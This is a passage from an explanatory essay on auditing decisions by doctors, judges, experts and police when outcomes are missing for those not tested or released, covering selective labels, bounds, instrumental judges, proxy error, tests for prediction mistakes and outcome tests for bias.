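For untested patients, the study counts "adverse events" in the 30 days after the visit: heart damage that doctors diagnosed late, a dangerous heart rhythm, or death. If a share $b$ of a group has an untreated blockage, the rate of these events is

$$A = \mu + \zeta b,$$

where $\mu$ is the rate without a blockage and $\zeta$ is the extra risk that a blockage brings. A high $A$ therefore points to a high $b$. Nobody knows $\mu$ and $\zeta$ precisely, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the threshold in the decision rules that emergency doctors already follow, which recommend considering a test when the 30-day rate is above 2%. They did not assume that 2% is the best threshold, only that doctors believe in it and would not knowingly leave patients above it untested.

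Neither criterion requires an accurate model. A poor model would select the wrong groups and reveal no errors, but it could not affect whether a group's tests come back negative or whether its untested members fall ill.

The results for tested patients were as follows.

| Fifth of tested patients, by predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per life-year gained | Share of all visits at this risk level that led to a test |
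|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The average test cost $89,714 per life-year, below the common limit of $150,000, so an audit of averages would have found nothing wrong. But 62.4% of the tests were predictably above that limit. The dollar figures assume that prompt treatment removes a quarter of the harm from a blockage, an estimate from randomized trials. The three lowest fifths stayed above $150,000 across the range of trial estimates considered in the study. This half of the audit has no missing outcomes, because it estimates only what would have been lost by cancelling tests that doctors carried out.

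Among untested patients eligible for treatment, 1.1% had an adverse event, so testing everyone would make no sense. But among the 0.9% with the highest predicted risk, the rate was 8.3%.

Doctors may have seen the danger but judged these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. They would still have ordered an ECG for such patients, because it is cheap and harmless and guides other treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG. In the highest of four risk groups, 4.3% of them had an adverse event, more than twice the threshold. Patients at high risk of a blockage may also die more often of other causes, which would raise $\mu$. But when Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out deaths and counted only dangerous heart rhythms and heart damage confirmed by a blood test, the rate in the highest-risk group was 4.9%.

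### Shifts that test more and shifts that test less

Adverse events show that these patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To study whether testing helps, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared 123,289 first visits across shifts, because the staff who first assess patients change from shift to shift and patients are tested more often on some shifts than on others. They adjusted for the patient's predicted risk and for the year, week, weekday and hour of arrival.

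On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, arriving on the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest-testing ones reduced the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. In one calculation, a high-risk patient's chance of being tested rose from 16.8% in the lowest-testing tenth of shifts to 19.9% in the highest. If that difference were the right one, three extra tests would have prevented about 2.5 deaths, which no treatment could achieve. In another calculation, which used a different statistical model and compared quarters of shifts instead of tenths, the chance rose from 5.8% to 32.3%. That would mean roughly one death prevented for every eleven extra tests, which is still a large effect but a less implausible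 one.

The comparison also assumes that a shift affects survival only through testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that low-risk patients did not benefit, though they might have if some shifts gave better care overall. But staff who are quick to suspect heart trouble may also give heart medication sooner, which would help the same high-risk patients.

The number of missed patients is very uncertain. If the quarter of shifts that test most saw everyone in the highest-risk fifth, the number of tests would rise by 15.6%. The figure is 99.5% if untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk, but the ECG check gives good reason to doubt that assumption. In a national sample of 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, the researchers classed 52.6% of tests as wasteful and estimated that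 the missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of those done. Those records contain no ECG results, so frailty is harder to rule out.

Payment for each test could explain the needless tests, since it gives doctors a reason to test patients at lower risk, but not why the same hospital also left high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors mispredict risk, and they offer some evidence of how. Among simple linear models, the one that best matched doctors' testing decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also tested patients with chest pain, the textbook symptom, more often than their risk justified.

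### Using the differences between decision-makers

A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so bail has no equivalent of the later heart attack. But a different judge might have released the same defendant. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. As with contraction, judges must differ in how they decide, their assignment must be as good as random, and defendants must behave the same way whichever judge releases them.

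For defendants with the same file, suppose judge 1 is more lenient than judge 2. Let $R$ be the share of cases a judge releases, and $F$ the share of all the judge's cases that end in a recorded failure to appear. Under one further assumption, the failure rate if everyone were released is

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid x) = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{R_1 - R_2}.$$

The further assumption is the difficult one. In the earlier example, 100 agitated defendants and 100 calm ones share the same file. Of the agitated defendants, 60% would miss court, compared with 20% of the calm ones, so the true rate is 40%. Suppose each judge hears 200 such defendants. The strict judge releases only the calm ones, and 20 of them miss court. The lenient judge also releases 50 agitated defendants, 30 of whom miss court, which brings the total to 50. The formula gives $(50-20)/(150-100) = 60\%$, which is the failure rate of the 50 extra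 people released, all of whom were agitated.

The answer would have been right if the extra releases had been representative of the file. Releasing 25 more calm and 25 more agitated defendants would have produced 20 extra failures, and $20/50$ is 40%. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only when differences between judges are unrelated to unseen risk in this sense, and they call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong. Judges who are good at recognizing risky defendants would violate the assumption, because the extra people released by more lenient judges would be riskier.

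Without that assumption, the two judges' records still narrow the range of possible rates. The strict judge's records again allow any rate from 10% to 60%. The lenient judge's cases include 50 known failures and 50 unknown outcomes, so they allow only 25% to 50%. Because both judges hear similar defendants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 25% and 50%. A threshold of 30% still falls within that range. Some economists narrow the range to a single number by extrapolating to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, but they have to assume how the trend continues.

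### Setting limits on the missing outcomes

An auditor can also state how much the unseen cases might differ from the seen ones. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) ask the analyst to set a lower and an upper limit on the gap in risk between unseen and seen cases with the same file. These limits give a range for the overall risk. The analyst can obtain them from judge assignment or from a related outcome that the records do contain, such as whether a rejected loan applicant defaulted on some other debt.

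This approach is most useful in reverse, when the auditor asks how large the gap would have to be to overturn a finding. Rambachan and colleagues call this figure the breakdown level. In the bail example, 20% of released defendants missed court, and the judge's threshold was 30%. The charge that the judge was wrong to jail the others holds only if fewer than 30% of them would have missed court, so it breaks down at a gap of 10 points. The actual gap was 40 points. An auditor would not know that, but could ask people who work in the courts whether a gap of 10 points is plausible.

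Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored private information, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the unseen differences between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be to eliminate this disparity. The method cannot determine whether differences that large exist, so the conclusion still depends on knowledge of lending.

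Ranges can also show which unseen outcomes are most worth observing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds on the average loss in the worst cases and ranks unseen outcomes by how much uncertainty observing each one would remove per unit of cost.

Sometimes a comparison has the same result whatever the missing outcomes are. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) look for such cases when auditing an algorithm. They consider its error rate in each of two groups, and the difference between the groups in how often it recommends the decision. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other algorithm can improve one of these three quantities without worsening another. Whether better alternatives exist matters legally in the United States, where a hiring procedure with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a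 less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well.

Liu and colleagues' test fills in every missing outcome in the existing algorithm's favour. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and the algorithm predicts that all of them will miss court. Judges released 70, and 10 of those missed court. The test counts all 30 jailed defendants as missing court too, so the algorithm is right 40 times and wrong 60 times. A rival algorithm that predicts the opposite for these defendants is wrong at most 40 times, so it makes at least 20 fewer errors whatever the jailed defendants would have done. Liu and colleagues prove that if an algorithm fails the full test, a single rival exists that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

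Such a strict standard of proof lets many poor algorithms pass. If judges had released only 45 of the 100, the records could not have shown the algorithm to be wrong more than 45 times, and no alternative would be certain to do better on this file. The test also requires recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of file, which excludes people whom judges never release. It applies only to rules that use recorded information, so it is better suited to auditing an algorithm than a judge. Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly if missing outcomes resemble recorded outcomes for people with the same file, but that would mean judges have no useful private information. Their draft of October 2026 does not apply the method to real data.

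### Asking experts

Bounds are widest where decision-makers always choose the option that hides the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested in 2018 that experts may deserve the most trust in these cases. Their method fits a model to the experts' decisions, which are always recorded. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that a hotline report will be investigated, the method labels the report harmless. It then trains the risk model on these cases and the cases with known outcomes.

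This corrected the model's predictions for dismissed reports on their artificial data, which they built so that confident dismissals were always correct. It made little difference on the real data, because call workers confidently dismissed few reports.

Usually only one expert sees each case, so in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction. They infer agreement only if the prediction depends on the decisions of several experts. They also warn that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

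That warning matters more for an auditor than for someone building a tool to help call workers. An auditor who fills in the missing outcomes with the experts' own verdicts will find that the experts were right in those cases, even if they were wrong. The method can still help an auditor compare one unusual worker with the rest, but it can't help find a mistake that all of them make.

Other experts can review the cases afterwards and estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* does this for 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 and organ failure or another arrest intervened in the rest. Three to five experts read a summary of each case and estimated the patient's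 chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

The study compared neural networks trained with and without these estimates. One was trained only on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes. Another was also trained to match the experts, and its training gave extra weight to known poor outcomes. Given one patient who recovered and one who did not, both networks gave the patient who recovered a higher chance about 88% of the time, so they would be rated equally good on the usual test. But for the patients with unknown outcomes, the first network's probabilities differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5. The first had learned from a group in which 68% recovered, whereas most of the experts' ratings of the chance of recovery were 1% or less.

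Matching the experts made the second network less accurate on patients with known outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.25. On these patients, the first network scored 0.116 and the second 0.407. Because the second network had learned to match the experts' pessimistic predictions, it gave far too low a chance of recovery to people who in fact recovered. A network trained to match the experts less closely scored 0.230 and differed from them by 12 points.

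The experts' estimates are still opinions. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about comatose patients, the experts may share the belief that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment. An auditor trained on the estimates would then fail to flag those decisions. It would measure whether the treating doctors agreed with other doctors, which helps find outliers but cannot show that the profession is right.

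### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Even complete outcome records can mislead if they measure something other than what the decision was about. An arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what a person did, so this problem affects the national version of the bail study, which counted re-arrests, more than the New York version. The hotline data record whether a child left the home, but a child at serious risk may still be better helped without being separated from the family. Health systems have used spending as a measure of illness, but a study cited by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues found that Black patients in the United States often incur lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A model trained on costs can therefore put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

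Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe such a stand-in, or proxy, by two error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the proxy is positive when the real outcome is negative, and $\beta$ the chance that it is negative when the real outcome is positive. If the real risk is $p$, a model trained on the proxy learns

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p).$$

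Suppose a hospital offers extra care to anyone whose chance of serious illness is above 30%. There are two groups of 100 patients, and every patient has a 40% chance. The doctors know this and correctly enrol all 200. The auditor's data record only whether each patient's spending was high, not whether the patient became ill. In group $a$, 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have high spending, so 42 of the 100 patients do. Group $b$ lives far from any hospital, and only 50% of its ill patients and 5% of its healthy ones have high spending, so 23 of the 100 do.

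The auditor predicts a risk of 42% for group $a$ and 23% for group $b$. Using the hospital's own threshold, it approves every enrolment in group $a$, marks all 100 in group $b$ as mistakes, and reports that the doctors favour group $b$. It is wrong about all 100 enrolments and wrong that the doctors favour group $b$. If the hospital followed its advice, 40 ill people would lose their extra care. Testing the model on new patients would not expose the fault, because about 23% of those in group $b$ would have high spending, as the model predicts.

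Someone who knew the error rates could undo the damage by solving for the real risk:

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

For group $b$ this gives $(0.23-0.05)/0.45 = 40\%$, the correct figure. Using group $a$'s error rates for group $b$ would give 16%, which leaves all 100 false charges in place. To make the correction, someone must therefore check who was really ill in a sample from each group.

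The decision can also change a proxy's error rates. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed data from a programme for high-risk patients, in which the cost of care served as a proxy for medical need. Among patients who were not enrolled, the proxy wrongly indicated need in 37% of those without medical need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, it wrongly indicated need in 64% and missed 13%. The researchers suggest that closer supervision raises enrolled patients' costs whether or not they are ill.

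At these rates, a patient with a 40% chance of real need has a 73% chance of appearing needy if enrolled, and a 47% chance if not. Even if the programme had chosen patients by lottery, an auditor comparing costs would conclude that it had picked the neediest. A bad proxy can therefore lead an auditor to miss real mistakes as well as to find ones that aren't there.

A flawed measure of the outcome can still support a finding of error if its flaws make the decisions look better than they were. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a stent as proof that a test was useful, although doctors sometimes insert stents that do no good. This makes testing look more useful than it is, so it cannot explain why so many tests looked wasteful. They counted adverse events other than death only when patients returned to the same health system, which makes leaving patients untested look safer than it was.

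## Can a model tell a mistake from private knowledge or different aims?

Even when an auditor has good evidence about the missing outcomes, a judge can defend a surprising decision by citing private information or a different threshold. Rambachan works out what an auditor must assume to be able to contradict such a defence using the records.

### When no pattern of choices can look mistaken

Rambachan calls a judge's beliefs accurate if, for every type of file, they match a failure rate consistent with the records. The judge may also have private information, as long as the estimates based on it average out to that rate. A judge makes a "systematic prediction mistake" if no combination of accurate beliefs, private information and aims that the auditor is willing to consider can explain the judge's observed choices.

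If any fact in the file may affect what a judge values, the judge's decisions and their outcomes can't prove a mistake, provided that the jailed people could have been at least as risky as the released people with the same file. For example, a judge releases many people who have missed court before, and half of them miss it again. The same judge jails many people with clean records, although only 4% of those released with clean records miss court. The judge might be using a different risk threshold for each file, such as 50% for people who have missed court before and 5% for people with clean records. These thresholds look perverse, but they fit the records if everyone jailed in the first group had a risk above 50% and everyone jailed in the second had a risk of 6%.

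Suppose instead that the judge must use one threshold for everybody, but the missing outcomes may take any value. Perhaps every jailed defendant was certain to miss court, and the judge could tell. A threshold of 90% risk would then justify every detention. It would also justify every release, unless some released group missed court more than 90% of the time. This explanation gives the judge implausibly good foresight, but we could disprove it only by knowing how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody saw. More data or a more accurate model would not help in either case.

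### Two assumptions that make mistakes visible

Rambachan's test therefore requires the auditor to assume that specific recorded facts affect only the judge's beliefs about risk, not the judge's aims. The auditor also needs an informative upper bound on how often jailed defendants would have failed, which requires an assumption about outcomes.

Let $x_0$ be the facts that may affect what the judge values, such as race or age, and $x_1$ the facts that affect only beliefs, such as earlier missed court dates. Let $f_{\text{released}}$ be the failure rate among released defendants with a given file, and $\bar f_{\text{jailed}}$ the upper bound for jailed ones. The judge passes if, for every $x_0$,

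$$\max_{x_1} f_{\text{released}}(x_0,x_1) \;\le\; \min_{x_1} \bar f_{\text{jailed}}(x_0,x_1).$$

Among people alike in everything that may affect the judge's values, each released group's failure rate must be no higher than the upper bound on any jailed group's failure rate.

A judge with accurate beliefs and a threshold $t$ releases only people whose risk, given everything the judge knows, is at most $t$. Every released group therefore has a failure rate of at most $t$, and every jailed group would have had a rate of at least $t$ if released. Private information changes who is in which group, but it can't make a released group's rate higher than a jailed group's. Rambachan also proves the converse for this class of aims. If the inequality holds, some threshold and some private information would produce exactly the observed choices.

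Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants who have never missed court and 100 who have missed it several times. All the defendants are of the same race and age, and the auditor assumes that nothing else affects what the judges value. The rota assigns similar defendants to a lenient colleague, whose results give an upper bound on how many in each group would fail to appear if all were released. Of 100 defendants who have never missed court, the colleague releases 90, and 12 fail to appear. If the other 10 would also have failed, the total would be 22, so that is the maximum. Each of the two judges released 60 such defendants, of whom 6 failed to appear, so at most 16 of the 40 each judge jailed would have failed, or 40%. Of 100 defendants who have missed court several times, the colleague releases 70, and 28 fail to appear, so the maximum is 58.

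| | Released, of 100 | Failed to appear | Failure rate among released | Upper bound among jailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, never missed court | 60 | 6 | 10% | 40% |
| Judge A, several missed dates | 50 | 15 | 30% | 86% |
| Judge B, never missed court | 60 | 6 | 10% | 40% |
| Judge B, several missed dates | 50 | 25 | 50% | 66% |

Judge A passes because the highest failure rate among released defendants (30%) is below the lowest upper bound among jailed ones (40%). Any threshold between 30% and 40% would explain all of Judge A's choices. Judge B fails because releasing the 50 people with several missed dates requires a threshold of at least 50%, while jailing the 40 who had never missed court requires one of at most 40%. Releasing those 40 and jailing a random 40 of the 50 instead would have added at most 16 failures and prevented about 20, with the same number of people in jail.

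Passing is weak evidence of good judgment. Judge A may have made many mistakes that the bounds are too wide to expose.

### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York City judges with the most cases, who decided 243,118 cases in total. Even if every recorded fact about a defendant were a yes or no, there would be 134,062 combinations of facts, with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore used a model, trained on defendants whom other judges had released, to sort people into ten groups by predicted risk. As in the heart-attack study, the model only forms the groups, so a poor model could cause the test to miss mistakes but not to find mistakes that the judges didn't make.

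Between 48% and 56% of the judges failed, depending on which facts the test allowed to affect their values. Some of the 25 judges tested would fail by chance, and correcting for this lowered the range to between 20% and 32%, or five to eight judges. Rambachan reports the lowest figure, "at least 20%", as does the 2024 published version. That figure covers only the 25 busiest of the 265 judges in the data.

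The exact count of judges who fail the test calls for some caution, because it seems to depend on how the risk groups are drawn. The corrected failure rate was 24% when only race could affect a judge's values and 32% when both race and the severity of the charge could. The rate should have fallen, since allowing more facts to affect a judge's values lets those values explain more of the judge's decisions. Rambachan rebuilt the risk groups for different versions of the test, which probably accounts for the rise.

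For every judge who failed, the largest violation involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) also reports that all the judges passed when the test covered only the middle of the range. The Danish doctors' errors were also clearest at the extremes. This may be partly because neighbouring groups in the middle differ little in risk, so the test has little to detect there.

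The judges who failed the test appeared to underreact to risk, treating safe and dangerous defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan measures this with odds, the chance of failing to appear divided by the chance of appearing. Suppose one group has an 80% risk and another 20%, so the odds are 4 and 1/4, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who believes the risks are 67% and 33% sees odds of 2 and 1/2, only a fourfold difference. The method can estimate how much of the difference a judge perceives, but it can't show which group's risk the judge got wrong. A judge who believes the risks are 75% and 43% also sees a fourfold difference, but is nearly right about the dangerous group and badly wrong about the safe one.

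### What a failed test does not show

A judge can fail the audit because of a prediction mistake or because the auditor was wrong about the judge's aims. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the New York data lack. These would undermine the result if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail that defendant. Judge B may have released single parents of small children, knowing they might miss court for lack of childcare but thinking jail would do too much harm. Judge B would then have predicted correctly and applied a higher threshold for jailing these parents.

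Auditors can defend their assumption about aims by trying several versions of it, as Rambachan did, or by appealing to the law. If the law forbids judges to weigh a certain fact except as evidence of risk, then a judge who fails the audit has either mispredicted risk or pursued a forbidden aim. Knowing that may be enough for a court administrator, but choosing a remedy requires knowing which of the two happened.

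The upper bounds assume that judges were assigned to cases as good as randomly. Rambachan's checks supported this assumption for the sample as a whole and for every subgroup except young Black defendants. This exception could matter because, in the version of the test where race and age could affect judges' values, three quarters of the judges who failed before the correction had their largest violation among Black defendants. The results held under a different way of bounding the missing outcomes, which assumed that the risk of jailed defendants was at most some multiple of the risk of released ones. They also held when failure to appear, violent re-arrest and non-violent re-arrest were treated as separate concerns, and at least 20% of judges again failed.

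A failed test also doesn't identify which individual decisions were wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig calculate the smallest share of a judge's caseload that an auditor would have to set aside before the remaining choices could be explained. Among judges who failed before the correction, the median share was 31% when a judge's values could depend on the defendant's race and age. But the cases set aside are whole groups of defendants, and many decisions within them may have been right.

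### Naming the other aims

Rambachan's test assumes little about the judge's aims. Kleinberg and colleagues instead listed aims that might justify the judges' decisions and checked them one at a time. Caring more about violence than about missed court dates is a poor justification for releasing defendants who were likely to miss court. Released defendants in the riskiest 1% for missing court were also re-arrested 62.7% of the time. In the simulation that re-ranked all defendants by their risk of missing court, re-arrests for violent crime fell by 15% with no change in the release rate, though that figure relies on imputed outcomes.

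This approach can't rule out an aim that nobody thought of or recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Half of the sixteen judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Their decisions matched the guidelines' recommendations much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who already knew the risks and were balancing them against other aims would have had no reason to change. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a judge might also follow an official guideline to avoid blame if a released defendant disappears.

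### The predicted judge

If judges depart from their own habits because they know something that isn't in the file, those departures should improve their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict, from the file alone, whether a judge would jail a defendant. They gave the model no data on whether defendants came to court. This "predicted judge" reproduces what judges usually do with a given file and leaves out anything else that influenced them in a particular case.

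The researchers then used contraction. They started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. When this predicted judge jailed as many extra people as the second most lenient fifth of judges did, it reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with the judges' 9.9%. It could also match the judges' reduction by raising the jailing rate 4.7 percentage points instead of 6.6.

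To test whether the model did better because it pooled many judges' decisions, cancelling out their individual quirks, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on single judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These models also did better than the real judges. They concluded that the unrecorded factors, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, were noise that judges mistook for useful information.

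The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants with safe-looking files, of whom 20 would miss court if released, and 100 with risky-looking files, of whom 50 would. The judge jails 40 of the safe-looking group and 60 of the risky-looking group. Because the judge reads people well, 12 of those 40 and 36 of those 60 would have missed court, so jailing them prevents 48 failures to appear. The predicted judge learns that risky-looking files usually lead to jail, and it jails all 100 defendants who have them. This prevents 50 failures, two more than the real judge prevented.

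But the judge did have useful private information, since in both groups the people jailed were riskier than those released. The judge erred by giving the file too little weight, and the predicted judge corrects this by always doing what the judge does 60% of the time. The New York result therefore shows that judges' departures from habit did more harm than good, if the aim was to get people to court. Some of those departures may still have reflected useful knowledge, or another aim such as keeping a family together.

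### Testing for knowledge directly

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that would have detected this judge's knowledge. If a decision-maker knows nothing useful beyond the recorded information, then among people with identical records, the decision should be unrelated to the outcome:

$$Y \perp D \mid X.$$

An analyst can test for private knowledge by pairing people whose records are identical, then repeatedly swapping the two decisions in randomly chosen pairs and counting the errors. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the decision-maker probably knew something that isn't in the records.

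Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. Doctors were right 55% of the time. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

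There is strong evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts, though an auditor who compared only these figures might conclude that they had nothing to add. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 pairs, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The test doesn't measure how much that knowledge helped.

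The doctors' extra knowledge may come from recorded facts that the score leaves out, rather than from intuition or private information. For example, the score ignores blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding worse and which some patients' records list, so a model with more inputs might do as well as the doctors. But the more inputs there are, the rarer it is for two patients to be identical on all of them, and pairing patients who are only similar can make a recorded difference look like private information.

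Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also mislead when the decision affects the outcome. An admitted patient can count as having needed admission by receiving urgent treatment in hospital, whereas a patient sent home counts only after dying or coming back. Some of the 42 pairs may therefore reflect the effect of admission rather than the doctor's foresight.

Even real knowledge may be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 30%, and a model puts a patient's risk at 70%. A radiologist's reading of the X-ray would change that to 55% or 85%. The reading improves the prediction, but treatment is right either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define the value of consulting the expert as

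$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_d u(d) - u(d_m)\big],$$

where $d_m$ is the best decision according to the model alone and $u(d)$ is the expected payoff from decision $d$ once the expert's view is known. The value is zero unless the expert's view can move the risk across the decision threshold.

Shah and colleagues compared a model with five radiologists who each read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. On average, adding a radiologist's reading made the predictions considerably more accurate. Among the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the reading had no estimated value in 11.2% when false alarms and missed cases were treated as equally bad. When false alarms were treated as five times as bad, which raised the threshold to five sixths, the figure was 97.4%, even though the radiologists' knowledge was the same.

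An expert who overrides a model may therefore have extra information and still be wrong to override it. To tell whether that happened, an auditor needs the expert's threshold, and so must again make assumptions about the expert's aims. The auditor also needs accurate probabilities. When Shah and colleagues distorted the updated probabilities in simulations where the expert's view had no value, their method reported a positive value in 23% to 40% of cases. Their X-ray results also treat the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so they can't reveal an error that most radiologists share.

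### When low skill looks like strictness

Many audits compare decision-makers who see similar cases and attribute differences in their decisions to different thresholds. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) shows how this attribution can be wrong, using the example of radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

Suppose two radiologists each see 100 similar patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 20 patients, 18 of whom have it, and misses 2 cases. The second diagnoses it in 35, 15 of whom have it, and misses 5. The second radiologist must be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, because if both could read X-rays equally well and differed only in caution, the one who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Someone who saw only the diagnosis rates might think the second radiologist was more cautious.

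Chan and colleagues found this pattern in the records of the US health system for military veterans, where radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss it more often. They estimate that differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. Radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so one who finds the images hard to read has good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often. If an auditor told that radiologist to be less cautious, false alarms would fall but missed cases would rise, while training could reduce both.

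Skill also complicates Rambachan's test. The test lets private information vary freely between decision-makers, so low skill alone doesn't count as a prediction mistake. A radiologist who gets little information from an X-ray, and knows it, can therefore pass. An auditor who wants to find poor diagnosticians needs a method like the one in the radiologist study.

That study needs stronger assumptions in return. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed when a patient who had left without a pneumonia diagnosis received one soon afterwards. This method could count infections that began after the X-ray and overlook ones that cleared up on their own. Rambachan notes that such studies also assume a particular statistical form for what the doctor sees, and that the doctor weighs errors the same way for every patient. A radiologist who deliberately uses a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia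 in frail patients, because it is more dangerous for them, would break the second assumption. If the data don't record frailty, the extra diagnoses could look like poor skill when they reflect a different aim.

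## Why can success rates point to bias where there is none?

Rambachan's test needs a detailed file on every defendant, but an auditor looking for racial bias often has only a few totals for each group: how many people the decision-maker dealt with, how many received a given decision, and how many of those decisions turned out well. The auditor wants to use these totals to tell whether the decision-maker applied a double standard, meaning a different decision threshold for each group.

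Much of the research concerns police searches. An officer who has stopped a driver for a traffic offence may search the car on suspicion that it contains drugs, weapons or other contraband. Here $D=1$ means a search, and $Y=1$ means the driver is carrying contraband. The "hit rate" is the share of searches that find contraband. If officers search drivers from one group at a lower risk of carrying contraband than drivers from another, they are accepting weaker evidence against that group.

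### Counting searches and counting hits

A benchmark test compares how often each group receives a decision. On I-95 in Maryland, Black drivers made up 18% of motorists but 63% of the drivers state police searched between January 1995 and January 1999. Like the raw racial gap in monetary bail, this disparity could reflect a double standard or relevant differences between the groups.

An auditor can adjust for recorded differences, but the adjustment is reliable only if the records contain everything relevant that the officers used. Otherwise the auditor attributes to race the effect of some fact missing from the data, an error called omitted-variable bias. For example, few databases record a driver's luggage. But *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) reproduces a police manual's list of warning signs that includes too much or too little luggage for the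 trip, along with duct tape, perfume, and a lawyer's business card.

Adjusting for too many factors can also mislead. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) gives the example of officers who search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods where many residents belong to racial minorities, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood would find no disparity, even though the officers hold minorities as a whole to a harsher standard.

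The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at results instead, an approach now called the outcome test. If a bank lends to Black applicants only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. By contrast, police officers who search Black drivers on weaker evidence should find contraband on them less often, so a lower hit rate suggests bias against Black drivers.

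An auditor can use the outcome test without knowing what the officer saw, because a search made on good evidence should succeed more often whatever the evidence was. The test also avoids the problem of selective labels, since it uses only drivers whom officers searched, and the records show what those searches found. Researchers have applied it to policing, lending, hiring, academic publishing and elections.

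### Why an average does not reveal a threshold

Suppose officers search any driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. They search 200 drivers from each group. In group A, 100 of the searched drivers have a 10% risk and 100 have a 40% risk, so the searches produce $10+40=50$ hits. In group B, 150 have a 10% risk and 50 have a 40% risk, which gives $15+20=35$ hits. The hit rate is lower for group B, so the outcome test suggests bias against its drivers, even though the officers used the same standard for everyone.

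Now suppose the officers do have a double standard and search drivers from group B whose risk is 5% or higher. They then search 200 drivers from group B, 100 with a 5% risk and 100 with a 45% risk. These searches produce $5+45=50$ hits, as many as in group A, so the outcome test does not detect the double standard.

| | Decision threshold | Drivers searched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
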